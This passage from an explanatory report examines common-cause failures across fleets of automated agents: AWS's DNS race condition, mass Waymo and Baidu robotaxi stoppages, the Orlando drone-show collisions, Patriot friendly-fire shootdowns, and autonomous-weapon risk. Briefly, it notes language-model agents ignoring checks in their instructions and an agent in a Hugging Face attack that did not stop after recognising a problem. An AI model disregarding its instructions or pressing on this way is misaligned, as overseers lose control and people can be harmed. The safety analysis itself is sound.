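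*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a second reconstruction, which builds on Younas's. The fault couldn't occur when the model treated an enactor's work as one uninterrupted action, but it appeared once the work was split into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Neither reconstruction could include AWS's internal details, but both show that the published sequence of events is possible.

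After the outage, AWS made its own model and used it to check a repair, which was ready by 22 October. Inspection beforehand might still have been difficult, since Howard says in Kazuya's transcript that engineers might run an ordinary test a million times without hitting the sequence that caused the failure. The model also showed that the original design was correct and that later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so even a perfect review of the design at launch would have missed it.

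Even a complete record of a failure involving language-model agents may not be enough to reproduce it, because the same starting point can lead to different actions. Engineers also can't list every action an agent might take. Repairs are harder to trust because an agent may ignore a check in its instructions, whereas an enactor always makes the check in its code. Yang and colleagues list this imperfect obedience among the ways agents differ from older software. Engineers can still model the ordinary code around the agents, such as their queues, locks and permissions, where many race conditions would occur.

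A language-model agent might recognise that something had gone badly wrong and stop, whereas Knight's router had no way to detect that 212 small orders shouldn't need millions of trades. But the attack on Hugging Face showed that recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop.

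## Vehicles and drones of one operator that stopped together or collided

Driverless taxis can do damage if enough of them stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars run by Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, then stood still at junctions and in traffic lanes, although nearly all of them later drove off by themselves.

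### Why the cars asked for help

A Waymo car has no driver and makes its own driving decisions. Waymo designed it to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and takes its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But following the rule doesn't guarantee that it is safe to go, since other drivers may not take turns properly when the traffic lights are out. The car therefore sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant, a staff member elsewhere, to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. If the answer comes within seconds, the delay matters far less than a crash would. Waymo adopted this practice early on, when it ran fewer cars, and says it worked well in smaller outages.

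It worked for several hours this time too. Waymo (2026) gave its account of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. The city's emergency services kept their own records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own sites have lost power |
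| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |

The reports peaked after the suspension because refusing new passengers did not move the cars that were already stuck. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, and its staff told a city hearing that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

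### How many cars stopped

Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages of its robotaxis, an average of 1.9 for each of the 829 that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. A Waymo spokesperson also indicated to The Voice of San Francisco that some cars had stopped more than once. The county transport authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that number is too high to be a count of vehicles and almost certainly comes from Waymo's count of stoppages.

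Even the corrected figure is a rough measure of the disruption. It includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or someone else's erratic driving, and a two-minute stop counts the same as a two-hour one. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, in which a person had to move the car in person. This fits Waymo's statement that more than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on, which means at most 63 did not. Some of those 63 cars had already parked out of the way, so fewer probably blocked a road until someone retrieved them.

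### A queue that outgrows its staff

A fleet that usually has plenty of staff can run short of them within minutes. Suppose the staff can answer 80 requests for help a minute and usually receive 20. If each car needed help independently of the others, more than 35 requests would arrive in only about one minute in a thousand, so the staff would seem more than sufficient. But if a citywide power cut raises requests to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 120 cars a minute until the power returns ten minutes later and requests fall back to 20.

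| Minutes after the lights go out | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 0 | None |

The queue takes 20 minutes to clear, twice as long as it took to build up, because the staff can shorten it by only 60 cars a minute once the surge is over. To prevent the queue, the company would need two and a half times as many staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Alternatively, it could have the cars request help less often. If they did so at only two in five of the same junctions, 80 requests a minute would arrive and the staff could just keep up. Waymo has since chosen the second approach, by sending its cars an alert when a whole district has lost power.

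The example leaves out that a waiting car can't send further requests from other junctions. The queue can therefore never exceed the number of cars, and new requests arrive more slowly as more of the fleet gets stuck. But stuck cars also get in the way of those still moving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others.

Answering requests in the order they arrive can waste the staff's time when cars block one another. Suppose car A asks first and gets its answer, but car B has stopped across its path and is 800th in the queue. Car A still can't move. If the staff had helped car B first, both cars could have left. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is hard for a company that treats each car as a separate case. He also suspects that poor handling of the queue made the delays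 worse than the staff shortage alone would have, but he calls this speculation. Waymo's later testimony confirms that requests overloaded the system but doesn't confirm that the system managed them badly. Amazon's virtual-server service had jammed in a similar way two months earlier.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure". The deployer probably wouldn't have found the problem by doing more tests of individual cars at dark signals, because the cars would have behaved as intended.

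### One group of people for the whole fleet

According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters report, gives the fleet size as more than 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas. Even with all 70 assistants on duty, there would be roughly 36 cars for each. If the same assistants serve every city, a blackout in San Francisco could also delay help for cars in Phoenix.

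The shortage spread to a second group of staff. Waymo runs a telephone hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews who need a car moved, and it told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had slowed its answers there too. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists the consequences:

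- Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.
- A stopped car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another car fully blocked a street that a fire engine needed in order to reach a burning building.
- Stopped cars blocked seven public-transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

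The mayor finally contacted Waymo himself. This should not have surprised the company, because something similar had happened on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Knight Capital also had a smaller failure the year before its disaster.

It is hard to tell how much of the gridlock Waymo caused, because the blackout would have jammed the streets anyway and the city accepts that its records can't separate the two. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but most of the evening's emergency calls didn't involve driverless cars. The queue doesn't explain every blocked road, since the car at the substation got in the way at about 2:20 pm, more than two hours before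 the requests surged.

Waymo lost an evening of fares, had to recover dozens of cars and apologized publicly. State regulators began looking into the incident, and Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Reuters that operators should face extra requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Such requirements could cost Waymo much more than the incident did.

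### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, driverless cars belonging to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on main roads across Wuhan. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). A traffic officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Later articles give figures from 80 to about 200.

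The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers didn't dare to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Human helpers may have been overloaded, as they had been in San Francisco. One passenger said that the car cut off each of his emergency calls and that he had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

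The police reported no injuries. Several outlets mention rear-end collisions. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says drivers behind couldn't avoid the stopped cars in time.

### What stopped them

The only official explanation is a preliminary one from the police, who blamed a "system failure" without saying which system had failed or why. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the results of a full investigation, but no final finding appears to have been published. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

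Neither of the two main unofficial accounts is well supported. In the first, Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were to collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* presents this as a preliminary finding of the investigation and credits Nikkei Asia and Reuters. Carscoops attributes the same claim to a single unnamed source, so several articles may be repeating one person's word. In the second account, which 凤凰网 gives without a source, the cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's central computers. A passenger recalled customer service saying that the network had failed, which fits this account but is weak evidence, since the person on the phone may have been guessing.

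A deployer would draw different lessons from the two accounts. If engineers sent the order, the cars obeyed their owner, and the mistake was to let one command reach so many moving vehicles. If the link failed, each car separately carried out a fallback, the action its designers chose for when it can't continue normally. Both would be common-cause failures. Baidu had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so some may not have been affected, but that wouldn't show which account is right, because either a command or a network fault can affect part of a fleet and leave the rest running.

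### Four months off the road

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. The service was its largest fully driverless operation in China and covered 3,000 square kilometres. Each car had completed up to 20 trips on an average day. At that rate, 100 idle cars would miss about 240,000 trips in four months, though the true loss was probably smaller because 20 was a peak figure.

The service returned in early August, but only in a few outlying districts. Passengers in one district could book and complete rides, while those in another could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

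After Baidu's failure, China suspended new permits for level 4 vehicles, which do all of the driving and handle their own system failures without a human taking over. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension prevented operators, including Baidu's uninvolved competitors Pony AI and WeRide, from expanding or starting new test projects. Existing services elsewhere could continue. Bloomberg's unnamed sources didn't know how long the suspension would last, and it is unclear whether it has ended. Baidu's shares fell 3.6%, according to 張's *彭博︰百度旗下蘿蔔快跑大規模故障後 內地停發高級別自駕許可*.

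### Safe for one car, dangerous for a hundred

Koopman told Fortune that designers generally program self-driving cars to stop and ask for help when unsure. This is usually sensible for a single car on a city street, because a stationary car can't run anyone over, the drivers behind can steer around it, and a recovery crew can reach it fairly soon.

Each of these advantages shrinks as more cars stop. On a road with two lanes in each direction, traffic can merge past one stopped car, but a second one beside it closes that side of the road. The jam behind them then delays the recovery crew. Recovery also takes longer because the stopped cars share the same crews. If a company has ten crews and each needs half an hour per car, it can clear one car in half an hour but needs five hours to clear a hundred.

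Stopping on a fast road isn't especially safe even for one car, and the risk adds up when a whole fleet stops. Suppose a car that stops in a middle lane has a 1% chance of being hit before a crew arrives. If a hundred cars stop this way and the collisions are independent, the chance of at least one collision is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice it would be higher, because most of the hundred would wait much longer for help.

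Testing the fallback on one car at a time does not reveal these problems. The test car stops, other traffic keeps moving, and a waiting engineer walks over to it. The fallback passes because it relies on other vehicles and people that would be stuck or busy in a fleet-wide failure.

Stopping could still be the least bad choice for every car in the fleet. A car whose driving software has crashed may be unable to steer to the kerb, and one that crosses a dark junction without detecting whether the way is clear could kill someone. The case against stopping is much stronger when the car can still drive, as most of Waymo's could. Smith has argued for years that engineers should set a minimum standard for what counts as a safe fallback. He thinks a car that merely pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3, the lower grade of automation in which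 a person must be ready to take over. The draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would similarly require a car to cope on its own when remote help fails.

### Two Waymo cars on a dead-end street

Vehicles from one fleet can also run into each other. In December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed while manoeuvring on a crowded dead-end street in San Francisco, then stayed there and blocked a third. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) quotes Waymo's confirmation. Staff had to drive both cars back to the depot.

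The incident was a small example of miscoordination, because all three cars had the same owner, which would have preferred any of them to back off. The damage was trivial, and human drivers often scrape each other's cars on narrow streets. Waymo has not publicly explained whether the cars could share their plans or whether each treated the others as ordinary traffic.

### The drone show in Orlando

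A much more serious collision happened on 21 December 2024 at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Sky Elements was flying a light show, in which hundreds of small drones form moving pictures in the night sky. Several drones collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries.

The following account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. The findings could change in the final version.

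1. The crew laid out 500 drones on the ground. About five of them wouldn't accept the data for the launch, and the crew worked on the Wi-Fi connection.
2. About five minutes before the show, all 500 were on the network. The crew restarted the whole fleet to make it ready.
3. Every drone then showed green except two, which the crew removed. The countdown began.
4. The drones were supposed to rise in even layers, but they didn't. The crew later found that it had never sent the launch file containing the final flight paths.
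5. As the drones moved to form their first picture, they shifted position and height, and some hit each other.

Two further mistakes together left a smaller safety area between the drones and the audience than the company's rules required, according to the NTSB. The crew had rotated the whole show by 7 degrees from its proper position, enough to put a drone 100 metres from the centre about 12 metres out of place. The rotation moved the electronic fence, a virtual boundary meant to keep the drones away from people, too close to the crowd. The crew had also set this fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

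The rotation alone can't explain the collisions, because turning every drone by the same angle around the same centre doesn't change the distances between them. The missing file is a more likely cause, but the preliminary report doesn't explain how it made the drones collide. Some drones may have been following different data from their neighbours, much as one of Knight's eight servers ran different code from the rest. If all of them had flown the same complete older show, they would presumably have stayed safely apart.

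The green lights resemble the single-agent tests that miss a fleet's failures. They correctly indicated that each of the 498 drones was ready to fly, but not that the show's flight paths were wrong. Sky Elements later proposed having a senior pilot confirm before each show that the crew had completed every step.

These drones had far less autonomy than the taxis. They followed paths that people had written in advance, and one pilot was responsible for all of them, so they barely count as agents under the definition used here. But they caused the only serious injury among the fleet failures described in this section. The Orlando fleet was dangerous even without making complex decisions, because one omission could affect hundreds of airborne drones, each weighing about a kilogram.

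Once the collisions had begun, the pilot judged it safer to let the show finish than to stop the remaining drones, because of the steps needed to pause the show and bring them down and because of the paths they were already on. Those drones completed the show and landed normally. The affected drones in the NTSB's account add up to about 48, or a tenth of those that took off. Halting the other 450 might have caused more collisions, so here too the obvious emergency action was not clearly the safe one.

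### Drone boats in a Navy trial

A stopped machine can also become an obstacle for the rest of its own fleet. In July 2025, the US Navy tested drone boats off California. Reuters reported the following month that one boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix the software, another struck its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats carried no crews and were meant to navigate by themselves, although people supervised the trial.

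Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Buying from different makers reduces the chance that one design fault disables every boat, but each boat then has to operate alongside others that its maker didn't design. Waymo's cars, by contrast, all run on the same driving system. Reuters' sources blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, but the public account doesn't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it too late or never received an instruction to avoid it. Each of these faults would need a different repair. For example, better sensors would not have prevented the collision if the boat had detected an object but predicted that it would move away.

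The Navy lost little beyond damaged equipment and time, since nobody was aboard either boat and a trial is the right place to discover such a fault. In regular service, boats will stall from time to time, and the other boats have to expect it. A boat that stops in open water is fairly safe if other vessels keep clear, and the vessels most likely to be nearby belong to its own fleet.

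## Weapons that take their own side for the enemy

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly everything in the air belonged to the US-led coalition. Its aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas protected by the Patriot air-defence system. According to the US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine. It also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

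A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer, launchers and a crew. The computer keeps a record, called a track, of each object the radar follows, and labels it as friendly or hostile. The crew normally decides whether to fire. In automatic mode the battery fires without waiting for the crew's decision, so it counts as an agent here, although its software follows fixed rules.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

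At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The hit instantly killed the pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence named in *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003).

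The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, reconstructed what happened:

1. The Patriot computer compared the Tornado's flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq might use, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
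2. The battery sent an electronic query asking whether the object was friendly, and got no reply.
3. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

The query in step 2 is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal and a device in the aircraft being queried replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply either. The Patriot computer still counted silence towards labelling an aircraft hostile, much as the coding agents took unexplained changes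 for sabotage.

The battery could have used two IFF modes to identify the Tornado. Its equipment for the encrypted one, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado didn't respond. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the aircraft's IFF system, and some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the system before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry considered the missing codes a contributory factor, though a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

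Poor communications made the error harder to catch. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The poor radio connection may also explain why they had no Mode 1 codes.

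The Defense Science Board found the same weakness in the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships. They didn't reliably exchange tracks or detect when two of them were following the same object. A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was poor.

### Machine, training or procedure

The computer's label was wrong, but "machine error" describes only a small part of what the inquiry found.

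| Where the fault lay | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equipment | The Tornado's IFF system failed without warning its crew |
| Computer settings | The criteria for a hostile missile were too broad |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, trust the system and recognise general threats, with too little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Rules for firing | The rules didn't stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft with a hostile label |
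| Planning | Return routes ignored the Patriot positions, and the battery lacked communications equipment and Mode 1 codes |

Only the first row describes a breakdown. The Patriot computer applied the criteria people had given it, and the crew followed their rules. Narrower criteria might have prevented the launch, but replacing the crew with a more obedient machine would not have.

The three safeguards that failed (the computer's label, IFF and the crew) were less independent than Scharre (2016) describes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The computer used the missing IFF reply to choose its label, and the crew relied on the label. One fault could therefore defeat all three, as with the three agents that approve an invoice after misreading the same date.

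Scharre also quotes an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The Army's training was more at fault than the crews, who had a minute to overrule a system they had learned to trust.

### A second shootdown and a destroyed radar

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriot batteries on standby so that they wouldn't fire automatically. On 2 April a battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Scharre, the track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, intending only to prepare, but it was in automatic mode and fired immediately.

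The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies as Lieutenant Nathan White. Army investigators couldn't establish why it hit the fighter. In Scharre's account, the battery fired at a target that didn't exist, and the interceptor's own sensor may have locked onto the fighter because it was nearby. If so, better identification of aircraft might not have helped. The Defense Science Board's summary instead indicates that Patriot had classified the fighter as a ballistic missile.

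The standby order was a reasonable precaution, but it left the battery one switch away from launching. The operator either didn't know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Knight Capital's staff similarly misunderstood the effect of a fix, which made their company's losses worse.

People also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy. Scharre reports that a day after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired at a battery whose radar had locked onto his aircraft, destroying the radar but killing nobody. The Defense Science Board says the F-16's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

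In the F/A-18 and radar cases, one deployer, the US armed forces, caused its own losses. The Tornado belonged to an ally, but a single coalition headquarters had overall command of both the aircraft and the battery.

### Ten hostile tracks in a thousand

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when almost everything it examines is friendly. Suppose a battery follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and its computer flags 99% of the hostile tracks but also 1% of the friendly ones. On average it flags 9.9 hostile tracks and 9.9 friendly ones, so half of its alarms are false. A crew told only that the computer catches 99% of hostile tracks might expect nearly every alarm to be real.

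The table applies the same classifier to other mixtures. The middle row uses the numbers from Iraq, treating each flight as one track.

| Situation | Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 990 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 410 | 98% |
| A heavy missile attack | 500 | 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |

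Trusting the computer is sensible in a heavy missile attack, when hesitating is likely to let a missile through. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Army had designed Patriot's procedures for heavy attacks, then used them in a war with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Training crews to trust the computer could therefore lead them to shoot down more friendly aircraft in that war, even if the computer was just as accurate as in a heavy attack.

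Patriot shot down two aircraft, far fewer than the imaginary classifier's 410. But those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable, according to Scharre. To raise only one false alarm for every nine real missiles in Iraq, a classifier could mislabel at most one flight in 41,000.

Treating a flight as one track also understates the number of chances for error, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. With about 60 batteries in the field, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Scharre points out that even a seemingly safe 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking a friend would lead to hundreds of such attacks across a few million encounters. Patriot and its crews were evidently far more reliable than that per encounter, but they still killed three people.

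### Scharre's case for mass friendly fire

Scharre, who wrote his report at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, thinks autonomous weapons could cause much greater losses. The US Defense Department's definition of such a weapon, quoted by Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". As Lundgren and Wood note, this covers missile interception systems that have existed for decades, and even landmines. Scharre is mainly worried about weapons that would fight without a person able to stop them. His argument has three premises:

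- Weapons of one type run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them.
- They can act faster than people can notice a problem, understand it and respond.
- Without a person approving each attack, a faulty weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition.

If all three hold, one flaw could turn many weapons on their own side before anyone intervened. Human soldiers also attack their own side, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands would make exactly the same mistake.

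The premise about identical software is well supported, but a common flaw causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it in many units at once. Scharre describes one such case, in which the computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. By contrast, other Patriot batteries presumably shared the overly broad missile criteria used in Iraq, but those criteria led to a death only when an aircraft with silent IFF descended towards a battery. Mass friendly fire would need a trigger that affected many units at once, such as a faulty code update that silenced every aircraft's IFF at midnight.

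People are also less varied than Scharre's comparison suggests. If an army trains every crew to trust the same computer, many crews may approve the same wrong label. They would still differ more than copies of a program, because some would hesitate or call headquarters.

### Twenty weapons and one label

Sharing a label can make friendly fire less likely. Suppose a friendly aircraft flies within range of 20 weapons, each of which has a 1% chance of labelling it hostile. If their errors are independent and each weapon fires on its own label, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If all 20 use one computer's label, with the same 1% error rate, the chance falls to 1%, but all 20 fire when that label is wrong. The table applies this to the 990 friendly aircraft in the earlier example.

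| Arrangement | Chance of an attack on each aircraft | Aircraft attacked out of 990 | Weapons firing at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels, each weapon fires alone | 18% | 180 | Usually 1 |
| One shared label | 1% | 10 | 20 |
| Separate labels, at least three must agree | 0.1% | 1 | 3 or more |

Separate labels and a shared label both lead to an average of 198 wrong shots. If each shot has an even chance of missing, an aircraft survives one shot half the time but 20 shots only about once in a million. More aircraft would still be lost with separate labels, about 94 compared with 10, because many more would be fired on.

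The danger Scharre describes arises when each of the 20 weapons has a different friendly aircraft of the same type in range. If each weapon has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all 20 aircraft come under fire is practically zero. If the weapons share a label for that type of aircraft, and the label has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that all 20 come under fire together. The average number of wrong shots is 0.2 in both cases, but an air force can replace an occasional loss more easily than a whole squadron.

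Requiring three weapons to agree works best in the table because the table assumes that their errors are independent. Any battery that queried the Tornado would have received no reply, and batteries using the same criteria would have found its descent equally suspicious. Agreement among three batteries might therefore have been little more reliable than one battery's judgment, unless one of them had a different source of information, such as the flight plan.

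### How long a fault can last

The damage from a fast weapon depends on how quickly people stop it and how much ammunition it carries. If 20 weapons each mistakenly fire at their own side once a minute, they would fire 60 times in three minutes and 600 times in half an hour. With only eight missiles each, they would run out after eight minutes and 160 shots. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to understand the problem would prevent none of these shots, while one who needs two minutes would prevent three-quarters of them. The number of friendly targets in range also limits the damage.

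People were at the controls in both fatal Patriot incidents, so human involvement doesn't guarantee that the first shot is right. Scharre accepts this but argues that the people were valuable because they could stop the weapon afterwards, which kept single errors from becoming mass friendly fire. He thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more aircraft, since a wrong label and silent IFF would probably have occurred together again.

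That is plausible, but the public reports don't show how much the crews helped. An estimate would require knowing how many friendly aircraft the computer labelled as hostile and the crews spared. If there were dozens, removing the crews could have caused dozens of deaths, but if there were none, crew approval before firing added little and the benefit came from being able to switch the batteries to standby.

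### Would people or machines identify targets better?

An automated system might recognise aircraft more reliably than a person, especially one who is tired or frightened. Scharre himself wrote in 2016 that image-recognition software already matched or beat people most of the time. His military example is C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases. It automatically marks a no-fire area around each friendly aircraft, which it can follow more precisely than a person could. A person still confirms each target before the system fires.

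People can make large mistakes without an autonomous weapon. On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. In the first official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the command that runs US operations in the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, also counts all three as friendly-fire losses.

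A human pilot probably shot down the three US F-15Es over Kuwait. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, though US officials hadn't publicly confirmed this. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says forces were on high alert after a drone killed six US soldiers, and many aircraft, missiles and drones were in the air. Investigators were checking whether the fighters' electronic identification had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew their routes, and whether the two sides could communicate.

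These possible causes closely resemble those of the Tornado's loss, although the suspected shooter in Kuwait was a pilot. If the reports are right, one person made the same mistake three times in a row, so human judgement doesn't always keep one error from becoming several. The incident is weak evidence that a machine would have done better, because a machine that also lacked IFF signals and flight plans might have fired too. It also wasn't a single-deployer case, since the suspected shooter and the victims served different countries.

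*AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by the US research organisation CNA, takes a less worried view than Scharre's. It finds that the commonly feared problems with autonomous weapons pose a low real risk of friendly fire, partly because these fears leave out the larger process in which armed forces use weapons, including planning, rules and command, which can stop an attack even if a weapon picks the wrong target. In the Tornado's case, however, much of that process failed too: the routes, the rules, the codes and the link to headquarters. An earlier CNA report (2017) fits this evidence better. It warns that US systems that work poorly together raise the risk of friendly fire, and that the problem could be even more significant for autonomous systems.

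### What limits on a weapon can cap

Restricting where a weapon may fire, for how long and at what targets can limit the damage even if its software is wrong. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to launch it at a known or likely target. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one.

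Each Harpy can destroy only one target, so 20 faulty Harpies could destroy at most 20 radars. A reusable drone carrying several missiles would have a higher limit. These limits are useful because they hold even if nobody knows what the flaw is. However, operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

A limit on target type is less dependable, because the weapon has to recognise the type correctly. In Iraq, the Army had assigned Patriot to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. This limit didn't protect the Tornado, because the computer had labelled the aircraft as a missile. A weapon that attacks only radars would spare infantry but could still destroy its own side's Patriot radars.

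### Simulated swarms that can't hit their own side

An armed swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with each other, would put many weapons close together. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a red swarm attacking a valuable target and a blue swarm defending it. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy and is more likely to destroy it at short range. In one battle, each side had 40 drones with identical weapons, and red destroyed every blue drone and the target. Red drones had instructions to steer around blue ones, while blue drones flew straight at the red swarm.

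The researchers then varied the numbers, firing rates and weapon ranges. They found that the defenders needed for success are roughly

2 × N × (a/d)^0.6 × 5e^(−1.8r),

where N is the number of attackers, a and d are the attackers' and defenders' firing rates, and r is the defenders' weapon range divided by the attackers'. The formula holds when r is above about 0.6. Against 50 attackers, a defender with equal weapons needs about 83 drones. If its drones fire twice as fast but reach only two-thirds as far, it needs about 99. Doubling the firing rate alone cuts the number needed by only a third.

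This model calculates each drone's survival from enemy fire alone, so no drone can damage another on its own side. One simulation can't show how common this omission is, but it matters a good deal here because the model recommends how many drones to use, and each additional drone is both a possible shooter and a possible victim. A swarm of 83 contains 3,403 pairs of drones that could mistake each other for enemies. A swarm of 99 has 19% more drones but 43% more pairs.

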